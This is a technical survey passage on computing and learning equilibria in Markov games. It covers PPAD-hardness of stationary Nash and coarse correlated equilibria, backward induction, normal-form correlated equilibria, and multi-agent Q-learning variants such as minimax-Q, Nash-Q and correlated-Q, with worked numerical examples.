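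With approximate equilibria, the versions differ even if play can start in any state. If there are 1,000 equally likely starting states and an agent can gain at most 0.01 on average by changing its policy, it might still gain 1 from ten of those states and nothing from the rest. To guarantee that the gain is at most ε from every state, the average must be at most ε/1,000.

Joint policies, like individual ones, can be stationary or time-dependent. The device may draw a joint action at each visit to a state, or choose entire policies once, before play begins. In repeated Chicken, for example, a device that draws once could pick one driver to dare in every round. A driver that learns only its current instruction can infer less about the other's future actions than one that sees its whole policy in advance.

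### Existence

Stationary Markov perfect equilibria exist in every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions. Shapley (1953) proved this for two-player zero-sum games and Fink (1964) for the general case. One proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For each product policy π, take all the product policies in which every agent plays a best response to π from every state. In each state an agent can mix its optimal actions in any proportions, so these policies form a convex set. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some π belongs to its own set of best responses, and this π is an equilibrium. No agent can gain from a deviation that depends on history either, because each agent faces an ordinary MDP when the others' stationary policies are fixed.

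Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, so stationary Markov CCEs exist too. The fixed-point theorem does not give an efficient way to find either kind of equilibrium.

### PPAD

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but the standard NP problems ask whether a solution exists. An equilibrium always exists, and the difficulty is finding one. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for searches of this kind.

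The central problem in PPAD is End of the Line. It uses a network of one-way links in which every node has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find any other node where a line starts or ends. There must be one, because a line in a finite network has to end. The network is too large to write down, so it is described by two short programs that compute the next and previous node from a node's name. If names have 100 bits, there can be about 10³⁰ nodes, and following the line to its end may take nearly that many steps.

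A problem is in PPAD if one can translate it into End of the Line in polynomial time. It is PPAD-hard if one can translate End of the Line into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if it is both. An efficient algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore yield efficient algorithms for all of them. Nobody has found one, and some widely used cryptographic assumptions imply that none exists.

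### Nash equilibria of one-state games

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-state game is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou published one of the main proofs in 2009, and Chen, Deng and Teng published the other, for two players, the same year. In a two-player game, the hard part is finding which actions each player uses with positive probability. Once those two sets are known, a linear program finds the probabilities, but with 20 actions per player there are about 10¹² pairs of sets to try. This difficulty comes entirely from simultaneous choice. If one player saw the other's action before choosing, we could find an equilibrium by working out the second player's best reply to each action, then the first player's best action given those replies.

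Finding an approximate equilibrium is easier than finding an exact one, but it can still be hard. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed ε, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta gave an algorithm for two-player games with n actions each that takes about n^(log n) steps, more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential. Some approximate equilibrium always has each player mix only about log n actions, in simple proportions, so the algorithm can try all such mixtures. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some small fixed ε no algorithm can do substantially better under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD, the assumption that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time.

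For larger ε, there are polynomial-time algorithms. The best guarantee for two players that Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) cite in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* is an ε of about 0.31. They showed, again assuming ETH for PPAD, that for any ε below 1, even 0.99, there is some fixed number of players at which finding an approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time. Any policies at all satisfy ε = 1, since no player can ever gain more than 1.

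### Stationary equilibria when players take turns

CCEs of one-state games are easy to compute, but Daskalakis and colleagues proved that stationary Markov CCEs are PPAD-hard to find, even with two players who take turns, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed accuracy ε. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford published a similar result at about the same time.

Correlation doesn't help here because only one player's action matters in each state of a turn-taking game. Replacing the joint distribution in each state with independent choices that have the same individual probabilities therefore doesn't change any player's return or what it could gain by deviating. If the original policy was a CCE, the new one is a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm for stationary CCEs would thus find stationary Nash equilibria of turn-taking games, which are PPAD-hard to compute.

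Daskalakis and colleagues proved that those Nash equilibria are hard to compute by translating a circuit into a game. The circuit's gates do approximate arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1, and its wires can form loops. Finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete. Each gate becomes a small group of states with two actions each, and the probability of one action represents the value on a wire. Rewards and transitions give the acting player an incentive to choose probabilities that satisfy the gate. These incentives would be easy to arrange if each state had its own player, but with only two players, the rewards that one gate needs can conflict with those of another, so the proof first rearranges the circuit to prevent this.

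This argument depends on play being able to revisit a state. A stationary policy must use the same probabilities on every visit, and the right probabilities depend on what happens between visits. A player's return therefore involves products of probabilities from different states and repeated visits, whereas a CCE of a one-state game involves only linear inequalities.

### When one player controls every transition

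The turn-taking proof left open whether stationary CCEs are hard to find only because they reduce to Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that they can be hard to find even when they don't reduce to Nash equilibria. In their games, both players act simultaneously and affect the rewards, but only one, the controller, affects the next state. Finding a stationary Markov CCE is still PPAD-complete, even when each player has only two actions. For the perfect version, this holds at some fixed accuracy and for any fixed discount factor that is at least 1/16 and less than 1.

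They started from a problem called Pure-Circuit, in which every wire carries 0, 1 or "undecided". A NOT gate must reverse a 0 or a 1, and an OR gate must output 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0. Marking every wire undecided would satisfy all these gates, so there is also a PURIFY gate with one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs, and if its input is undecided, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

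Each wire becomes a state where both players choose 0 or 1. The second player gets a reward of 1 for matching the controller and 0 otherwise. The controller gets a reward of 1 if the second player chooses 1, so the controller's own action affects its total reward only by influencing which state comes next. The wire's value is 0 if the second player chooses 1 with probability 1/4 or less, 1 if that probability is 3/4 or more, and undecided in between.

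Two properties, which the paper calls gadgets, make the players' probabilities follow the circuit:

- **Forcing.** If one of the controller's actions leads to a future worth at least 1/256 more than the other, the controller has to choose it with probability at least 15/16.
- **Copying.** If the controller chooses an action with probability at least 15/16, the second player has to choose the same action with probability above 3/4.

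For example, suppose a NOT gate has input u and output v. In the state for v, the controller's action 0 leads to the state for u, and action 1 leads to a permanent state worth 1/2. The discount factor is 1/16, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the input is 0, the state for u is worth at most 19/64 (about 0.30). The controller prefers the permanent state, so forcing makes it choose action 1, and copying makes the second player do the same. The output is therefore 1. If the input is 1, the state for u is worth at least 45/64 (about 0.70), so both players choose action 0 and the output is 0. The OR and PURIFY gates work in a similar way with different permanent values.

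Copying has to hold even though a mediator can correlate the players' actions. Suppose the controller chooses 1 with probability 15/16 but the second player chooses 1 with probability 3/4. Under any correlation, they match with probability at most 13/16. If the second player always chose 1 in this state, they would match with probability 15/16. After scaling, this raises the second player's current reward by at least 15/128. The deviation could also break useful correlation in later states, but with a discount factor of 1/16, the resulting loss is at most 8/128. The second player therefore gains at least 7/128, or about 0.055, by deviating.

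The gains are much smaller for forcing. A controller that plays the worse action with probability above 1/16 could gain more than 1/16 × 1/16 × 1/256, or about 0.000015, by switching. The theorem allows the accuracy to stay fixed as the circuit grows, but this construction requires a very fine accuracy.

The result requires shared control of the rewards. If the controller's actions don't affect rewards, the other players can compute a CCE separately in each state. The controller then solves an ordinary MDP, and the whole calculation takes polynomial time.

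### Incentives on average and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

The results so far at a fixed accuracy are for perfect equilibria. For the non-perfect version, Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness directly only when the accuracy is c/S for some constant c, where S is the number of states. An average gain that small means that no state has a large gain, as in the example with 1,000 starting states. With a fixed average gain, the players can ignore their incentives in a small fraction of states, so their probabilities may satisfy most of the circuit's gates but not all. The proof then works only if satisfying most gates is also hard.

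Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had conjectured this in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). They proposed that, for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy at least a fraction 1 − δ of the gates to within ε. This became known as the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, after the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs (PCP), which gives a similar result for NP. δ has to be small, and *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives values of δ above which some versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

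In early October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture. It was one of 722 mathematical manuscripts that, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), still awaited full verification. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means the circuit is only slightly larger than the End of the Line problem it encodes, as the original conjecture required.

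Daskalakis and colleagues showed that, if the conjecture holds, finding a non-perfect stationary Nash equilibrium at some fixed accuracy is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. The same then holds for non-perfect stationary CCEs. Farina and colleagues proved the corresponding result for games with a single controller by assuming a version of the conjecture for Pure-Circuit, which Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) showed to be equivalent to the original. In their proof, the controller gets a small extra reward for choosing a different action from the second player. Without this reward, gains from correlation in some states could offset failures to copy in others when averaged across states. If OpenAI's proof is correct, all these results hold without the assumption.

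Some later papers still treat the conjecture as an assumption. For example, *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof but states its own result about matching markets as conditional on the conjecture.

A correct proof of the conjecture would establish PPAD-hardness, but not that PPAD-hard problems take a long time to solve. Proving that they do would also prove that P is different from NP. ETH for PPAD therefore remains an assumption, and the running-time bounds that depend on it, such as Rubinstein's, remain conditional. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported refutations of the better-known ETH for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. As Deng and colleagues point out, these results would not directly contradict ETH for PPAD. The reported 3-SAT algorithms reduce the exponent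 only by factors that are powers of a logarithm, and ETH for PPAD already allows savings of that size.

### Time-dependent policies and backward induction

If policies can change from step to step, a Markov CCE is easy to compute when the game is known. For a game with H steps, the method is backward induction:

1. At the last step, solve a linear program in each state to find a CCE of the immediate payoffs.
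2. Record each agent's expected payoff as the value of that state at the last step.
3. Move one step back and build the stage game in each state from the immediate rewards and the values just recorded.
4. Find a CCE of each stage game, record the new values, and repeat until the first step.

The method solves one linear program per state and step. It also works for infinite discounted games, because rewards in the distant future hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01, about 46 steps are enough, and the agents can do anything afterwards. The resulting policy needs a separate table of probabilities for each step.

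In the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues, backward induction performs the same value iteration that failed to converge. This is a problem only for a stationary policy, because a time-dependent policy can choose differently at different steps.

In turn-taking games, backward induction also produces a Nash equilibrium, because each stage game has only one player with a real choice. When agents move simultaneously, finding a Nash equilibrium of even one stage game can be PPAD-hard. For two-player general-sum games, the results are:

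| Equilibrium | Players take turns | Players act simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, one step | each picks its best action | PPAD-complete |
| CE or CCE, one step | each picks its best action | linear program |
| Nash, time-dependent | backward induction | PPAD-hard |
| Markov CCE, time-dependent | backward induction | backward induction with linear programs |
| Nash or Markov CCE, stationary | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

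Stationary equilibria are therefore hard to compute even when agents take turns, while time-dependent Nash equilibria are hard only when agents act simultaneously. Daskalakis and colleagues also gave an algorithm that lets agents learn a non-perfect time-dependent CCE without knowing the game in advance, using polynomially many samples and shared randomness.

### Drawing the correlation once

So far, the device has drawn a new joint action each time the players reach a state. If it instead chooses the players' entire policies at the start, computing an equilibrium can become easier or harder, depending on what a player knows when it decides whether to deviate.

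Computing CCEs becomes easier in games with a single controller. Farina and colleagues note that no-regret learning (covered in a later section) can efficiently produce a distribution over stationary policies from which no player gains by committing to a deviation in advance. A single random draw links the players' actions across states and visits, so this distribution is not a stationary Markov CCE. In general Markov games, there are also hardness results for independent no-regret learning.

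A normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) is more demanding. A mediator privately shows each player its whole recommended policy before play begins, and the player must still have no reason to deviate. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ordinary backward induction fails. Player 1 first chooses whether to stop with a payoff of 5/4 or enter a second stage, where each player chooses a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0.

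Tossing a coin to choose between the two concerts is a correlated equilibrium of the second stage and gives player 1 an average of 1.5, so by backward induction player 1 should enter. But if player 1 sees its whole policy in advance and is told to choose Stravinsky, it can stop and get 1.25 instead of entering and getting 1. Stopping only in that case would raise its expected payoff from 1.5 to 1.625. It could not do this if it received the recommendation only after entering.

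To repair the method, Anagnostides and colleagues use a CE in which a player expects the same payoff whatever recommendation it receives. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, including choosing Bach for certain. The correlated equilibrium of Chicken that pays 5 doesn't, because a driver expects 7 after hearing "dare" and 4 after hearing "swerve". To find such a CE approximately, the algorithm tries every combination of constant payoffs for the players from a grid and solves a linear program for each. With two players and a grid spacing of 0.01, it solves about 10,000 linear programs per stage game. Backward induction with these equilibria gives an approximate NFCE of the whole game when the recommendations for different states are drawn independently.

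The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε if the number of players is fixed, but it grows exponentially with the number of players. In general, algorithms that produce independent recommendations cannot avoid this growth. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that computing an approximate NFCE with independent recommendations is PPAD-hard in two-step games with many players, even if each has only two actions. It is also PPAD-hard with three players if ε is exponentially small.

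In games where a strategy is a point in a continuous space, CEs can be as hard to compute as Nash equilibria, even with two players. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proves this for approximate CEs when each player's strategy is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. The result applies to algorithms that must output an explicit list of joint strategies with their probabilities, where the list's length may grow only polynomially with d. The required accuracy becomes finer as d or the permitted length grows.

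Extensive-form games, which represent play as a tree and can hide earlier moves from a player, also have very large strategy spaces. A full plan gives an action for every situation a player might face, so the number of plans can be exponential in the size of the tree. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, November 2026) proves that finding an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players, as long as players remember what they have seen and done. The algorithm first finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, which can be done within PPAD. It then selects a small set of joint plans that preserves every player's possible gains from deviating, and uses a linear program to adjust the plans' probabilities until no gain remains. If the tree has N end points, the resulting equilibrium uses at most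 1 + N(N − 1) joint plans, or 91 when N = 10.

Cheval and colleagues also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the NFCE may use only a specified number of joint plans, roughly quadratic in the size of the tree. It is unknown whether it remains PPAD-hard without that limit. Deciding whether an extensive-form game has an NFCE with total payoff above a given threshold is harder. Cheval and colleagues had earlier shown that this is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Horn later strengthened the result to EXPTIME-hardness, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproven assumption.

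## Learning values by solving a game at every state

In a discounted game with no last step, one can repeat the backward induction calculation indefinitely. Each round solves a stage game at every state and uses the resulting values in the next round's stage games. If the rewards are zero-sum, the values are guaranteed to converge, and a sampled version of the method can learn them from experience. Neither result is guaranteed for general rewards.

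### Shapley's value iteration

For two players with opposed rewards, one round of Shapley's method turns a guess v of the state values into a new guess Tv:

(Tv)(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ].

As before, val is the value of the zero-sum stage game. The method works because changing each entry of a payoff table by at most d changes the table's value by at most d. To see why, suppose each entry of table A is within d of the same entry of table B. If the row player uses its best mix for A in table B, its guaranteed payoff is at least val(A) − d, so val(B) ≥ val(A) − d. Swapping the tables gives val(A) ≥ val(B) − d, so |val(A) − val(B)| ≤ d.

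Now take two guesses, v and w, that differ by at most D in any state. Their stage games contain the same rewards, so their entries differ by at most γD, and so do the new guesses:

max |Tv − Tw| ≤ γ max |v − w|.

A function with this property is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, the vector of true state values. Every round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two states and γ = 0.9. In state 1 the players play matching pennies, which has value 0. In state 2 the row player's payoffs are 0 and 3 in the first row and 2 and −1 in the second. If the row player mixes its rows equally, it expects 1 against either column, and this is the value of the table. Play always moves to the other state, so each round computes v(1) = 0 + 0.9 v(2) and v(2) = 1 + 0.9 v(1) from the previous values:

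| Round | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.263 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.737 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.263 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 3.837 |
| Limit | 4.737 | 5.263 | 0 |

The error shrinks by exactly 10 per cent per round and takes 60 rounds to fall below 0.01. It shrinks faster in some other games, such as the matching game with the irrational value of about 0.562, where the first three rounds give 0.5, 0.556 and 0.561. That game has a discount factor of 1/2 and continues only when both players choose action 1, so near the solution each round removes about 90 per cent of the error.

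Small errors in the values cause limited losses in play. If every value is within δ of the truth, a player that solves the resulting stage games and plays those solutions guarantees itself at least the true value minus 2γδ/(1 − γ). For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.18.

### Minimax-Q

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in his 1994 paper, replaces them with samples. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) for every combination of state, own action and opponent's action. After seeing both actions, its reward r and the next state s′, it updates

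Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γV(s′) ].

It then recomputes V(s) and its policy in state s with a linear program:

maximise V subject to Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, b) ≥ V for every opponent action b,

where the π(a) are non-negative and sum to 1. Each constraint says that the policy earns at least V against one of the opponent's actions.

Suppose a learner in the matching game estimates 1 for each matching outcome and 0 for each mismatch, with V = 0.5. Both players choose action 1, and the game continues. The target is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so with α = 0.2 the estimate for that outcome rises from 1 to 1.05. The linear program now gives action 1 a probability of 1/2.05 ≈ 0.488, and V rises to 0.512.

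Littman's paper did not prove convergence. According to Garrido-Merchán, the proof follows from a general analysis that Szepesvári and Littman published in 1999. The proof requires the players to try every joint action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry must add up to infinity, so that learning never stalls, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. The estimates then converge to Shapley's values however the opponent behaves, as long as it keeps trying all its actions. Littman's soccer experiments did not meet the step-size condition, because they multiplied the step size by 0.9999954 after every step, which makes the sum finite, at about 217,000.

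After a million training steps, the two minimax-Q policies in those experiments won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of their games against challengers trained to beat them. An equilibrium policy would win half, so neither had fully converged. Both policies trained by ordinary Q-learning won none. But against a hand-written policy, a policy from two Q-learners trained against each other won 76.3 per cent of its games, compared with 48.1 and 53.7 per cent for the minimax-Q policies. Littman attributes this to luck, since the Q-learning policy happened to contain a perfect defence against that opponent.

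Minimax-Q also does not adapt to exploit a weak opponent. Its policy is the same whether the opponent is an expert or plays at random.

### Nash-Q and its assumption

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the method to general-sum games. Each agent observes all actions and rewards and keeps a table of estimates for every agent. After joint action a in state s, it updates the table of each agent i:

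Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′) ].

Here Nashᵢ(s′) is agent i's expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game that the current tables define at s′. With five agents that each have five actions, an agent stores 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 numbers per state. Factored value functions, covered in a later section, can avoid tables of this size in team games.

The convergence theorem allows two kinds of stage equilibrium. In a global optimum, every agent gets its highest payoff in the table. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent would lose if the others deviated. The stage games met during learning must either all have a global optimum or all have a saddle point, and all agents must always use equilibria of that kind.

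Both conditions restore the property behind Shapley's proof. The payoff at a global optimum is the largest entry in an agent's table, which cannot move by more than the largest change in an entry. For saddle points, let M and N be two games whose entries differ by at most d, with saddle points σ and τ. For every agent i,

Mᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ Mᵢ(σᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) ≤ Nᵢ(σᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) + d ≤ Nᵢ(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) + d.

The first step holds because the others' deviations don't hurt agent i at σ, and the last step holds because τᵢ is a best response. Swapping M and N gives the other direction.

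The agents cannot switch between global optima and saddle points when selecting equilibria. In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does. Hunting stag together is a global optimum worth 4 to each hunter, and hunting hare together is a saddle point worth 2. Switching from the first equilibrium to the second would halve the value even if the payoffs stayed the same.

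Zero-sum games always have saddle points, and in team games the best joint action is a global optimum. Few other games qualify. A game fails, for example, if two robots have to lift a load together in one state and race for an item in another. A single stage game can also fail both conditions, as in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
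|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

No outcome gives both players 2, so the game has no global optimum. It also has no saddle point, because in every equilibrium a player can lose if the other deviates. This is true for both players in the two deterministic equilibria. In the random equilibrium, player 1 chooses A with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3, which would fall to 1/3 if player 2 always chose B.

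Even if the true values satisfy a condition, the estimates may not satisfy it during learning, and Garrido-Merchán points out that nobody can check in advance whether they will. The theorem also needed correcting, because Hu and Wellman's original 1998 proof relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction, and *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to that lemma. The paper also gave stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds.

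Nash-Q can still converge when the conditions that guarantee convergence are not met. Hu and Wellman tested it in two grid games whose stage games did not meet them. It converged every time in the first game, which has only one set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three.

### Friend-or-Foe Q and correlated-Q

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, avoided the search for a Nash equilibrium by having each agent label every other agent a friend or a foe. An agent needs only its own table, and replaces Nashᵢ(s′) with

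max over π, min over b, of Σₐ π(a) Qᵢ(s′, a, b),

where a is a joint action of the agent and its friends, π is a distribution over such actions, and b is a joint action of its foes. The agent therefore assumes that its friends will help it and its foes will hurt it. If everyone is a friend, the formula reduces to the largest entry in the table. With one opponent labelled a foe, it is the minimax-Q update.

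The estimates converge in any finite discounted game under the same sampling conditions as minimax-Q, because maxima and minimax values both satisfy Shapley's inequality. The limits depend on the labels. Friend-Q learns the values of a Nash equilibrium if the game has a global optimum at every state, and Foe-Q does so if the game has a saddle point at every state. In other games, the limits may not be the values of any equilibrium.

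Correlated-Q, which Greenwald and Hall introduced in 2003, uses a correlated equilibrium μ of the stage game instead. Its next-state value for agent i is Σₐ μ(a) Qᵢ(s′, a). A linear program can find μ, but the agents need every agent's Q-table, a shared random device and a rule for choosing among equilibria. The rule can, for example, maximise the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off agent.

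No theorem guarantees that correlated-Q converges in all general-sum games. In two-player zero-sum games, both players get at least their minimax values in any correlated equilibrium, and since the payoffs sum to zero, they get exactly those values, so correlated-Q learns the same values as minimax-Q. In team games, maximising the sum of the players' payoffs selects the largest entry in their shared payoff table, as Friend-Q does.

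The methods assign different values to Battle of the Sexes:

| Method | Value to player 1, player 2 | Payoffs if both act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-Q, choosing (A, A) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Nash-Q, choosing (B, B) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Friend-Q | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Foe-Q | 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| Correlated-Q, helping the worst-off | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

With Friend-Q, each player goes to its own favourite place and expects the other to come too, so they never meet. With Foe-Q, each player goes to its favourite place only a third of the time, because it assumes the other is trying to avoid it. Foe-Q's values are accurate, but its policies are not an equilibrium, since either player would get 4/3 by always going to its favourite place. With Correlated-Q, a coin toss decides which of the two places both players go to.

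### Why the general-sum update can jump

Suppose the agents use Nash-Q and always choose the equilibrium with the larger total payoff. In Battle of the Sexes, both deterministic equilibria have a total of 3. If player 1's payoff at (A, A) is 2.001, the rule selects (A, A), which is worth 2.001 to player 1. If that payoff is 1.999, the rule selects (B, B), which is worth 1 to player 1. Changing one entry by 0.002 therefore changes player 1's value by 1.001. A contraction with γ = 0.9 would allow the value of the preceding state to change by at most 0.0018.

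Learned estimates are always slightly wrong, so they may cross such a tie repeatedly. Each time they do, player 1's discounted future value for an action leading to this game jumps between about 1.8 and 0.9.

Changing the selection rule only moves the jump. Suppose each player gets a bonus of t for choosing A. If t is below −1, the only equilibrium is (B, B), and if t is above 1, it is (A, A). Any rule has to switch somewhere in between, and wherever it switches, at least one player's payoff jumps.

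*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example in which both players get 1 for meeting at the first place, α for meeting at the second, and 0 otherwise. The usual selection rules switch from the first place to the second as α passes 1. Here the value stays continuous, because both equilibria are worth 1 at the switch, but the policies change completely. Errors in the estimates can therefore destabilise behaviour even when the players share the same rewards.

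Values can also jump when there aren't several deterministic equilibria to choose between. Suppose only player 1 has a real choice, between two actions. The first gives player 1 a payoff close to 1 and player 2 a payoff of 3. The second gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 0. If player 1's payoff from the first action rises from 0.999 to 1.001, player 1 switches to that action and player 2's value jumps from 0 to 3. Correlated-Q has the same problem, because a correlated equilibrium also requires player 1 to take its better action. Unlike the jump in Battle of the Sexes, this kind can also occur in turn-taking games.

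When the game is known and has a fixed last step, backward induction works despite the jumps, because it solves each stage game only once. Without a last step, the values may never converge. Even if they do, they may not determine the policies, as Zinkevich and colleagues showed with turn-taking games.

### Smoothing the stage solution

One way to avoid jumps is to replace exact best responses with smoothed ones. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, every agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(λu(a)), where u(a) is the action's expected payoff given the other agents' policies. Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. As the precision λ grows, the agents favour better actions more sharply, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

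In Battle of the Sexes with λ = 1, there is a single smoothed equilibrium, in which each player goes to its favourite place with probability 0.571. The equilibrium is unique because a change in either player's probability changes the other's response by at most three quarters as much. Raising player 1's payoff at (A, A) from 1.999 to 2.001 now changes its value by less than 0.001. But the players miss each other 51 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 0.73. With λ = 10, the game has three smoothed equilibria, two of them close to the deterministic Nash equilibria, so a selection rule could again jump from one equilibrium to another.

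Gonzales and colleagues combine smoothing with risk aversion, which gives a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium (RQRE). A risk-averse agent evaluates its policy as if the others might act less favourably to it than they do, with a penalty for assuming behaviour far from their current policies. In Stag Hunt, if the other hunter is equally likely to choose either action, hunting stag has an average payoff of 2, the same as hunting hare. Under one common formula for risk aversion, −log E[exp(−u)], where u is the payoff, the value of stag falls to 0.68 while the value of hare stays at 2.

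Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, learns such equilibria in games that last H steps. In each episode, it:

1. Works backwards from the last step, using past data to fit each agent's action values as a weighted sum of d features of the state and joint action.
2. Adds a bonus to the values of combinations it has rarely seen, to encourage exploration.
3. Finds an approximate RQRE of the stage game given by these values.
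4. Plays the resulting policies and records the data.

The analysis assumes that the action sets are finite and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The RQRE's action values must also be linear in those features. The number of states can be infinite. Regret here is the sum over episodes of the largest gain any agent could make by deviating, measured with the smoothing and risk adjustments included. After K episodes it is, with high probability, at most

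Õ( LB √(K d³ H³) ) + KH [ ε_env + L(ε_pol + ε_eq) ],

where B bounds the values, L measures how strongly the adjustment for random transitions can magnify errors, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. The three ε terms are errors in estimating the two kinds of risk, from the environment and from the other agents, and in solving the stage games. Average regret per episode therefore falls in proportion to 1/√K until it reaches a floor set by those errors. Zero regret corresponds to an RQRE, which need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

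Gonzales and colleagues also prove that the policies change by at most a constant times the largest change in the estimated payoffs. Such a bound requires a unique stage equilibrium. Weak smoothing alone does not ensure uniqueness, as Battle of the Sexes with λ = 10 shows.

The researchers tested RQRE-OVI in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. RQRE-OVI and a risk-neutral version of it both learned faster and reached higher returns than a similar algorithm that solves for Nash equilibria. The researchers suggest that the Nash algorithm kept switching between equilibria, which disrupted the division of labour.

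Risk aversion made more difference when the partner behaved unexpectedly. When the partner took a fixed action instead of its trained one 30 per cent of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their original performance, while the Nash, risk-neutral and less risk-averse agents kept under 40 per cent. When paired with a Nash-trained agent they had not trained with, moderately risk-averse agents earned about two to three times as much as that partner. This compares the two cooks with each other, so it does not show that the mixed pairs delivered more soup.

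Risk aversion lowered returns in a grid version of Stag Hunt. The most risk-averse agents settled on hunting hare and had a team return of about 20, while the least risk-averse hunted stag and reached about 60.

### Learning values more slowly than policies

In the algorithms so far, each agent must see the other agents' actions, and in most it must also see their rewards. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that two opponents can learn without either. Each player sees only the state, its own action and its own reward, and need not know that it has an opponent.

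A player keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a separate estimate v(s) for each state. At each step, it:

1. Chooses action a with probability π(a), proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ). The temperature τ is the inverse of the precision λ above.
2. Updates v(s) ← v(s) + β [ Σₐ π(a) q(s, a) − v(s) ].
3. After seeing its reward r and the next state s′, updates q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α/π(a)) [ r + γv(s′) − q(s, a) ], with the step size α/π(a) capped at 1.

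Dividing by π(a) compensates for rare actions. An action with probability 0.1 gets a tenth as many updates as it would if the player always chose it, but each update is ten times as large.

The step size β shrinks faster than α, so the state values eventually change much more slowly than the action values and policies. Over short periods, the players are in effect repeating a zero-sum game with fixed payoffs, and smoothed best responses converge in such games. The state values drift towards the value of that game, as in a slow version of Shapley's iteration. Because the players estimate v separately, their estimates may not sum to zero, so the game they are learning may not be exactly zero-sum at first. This discrepancy provably disappears in the long run.

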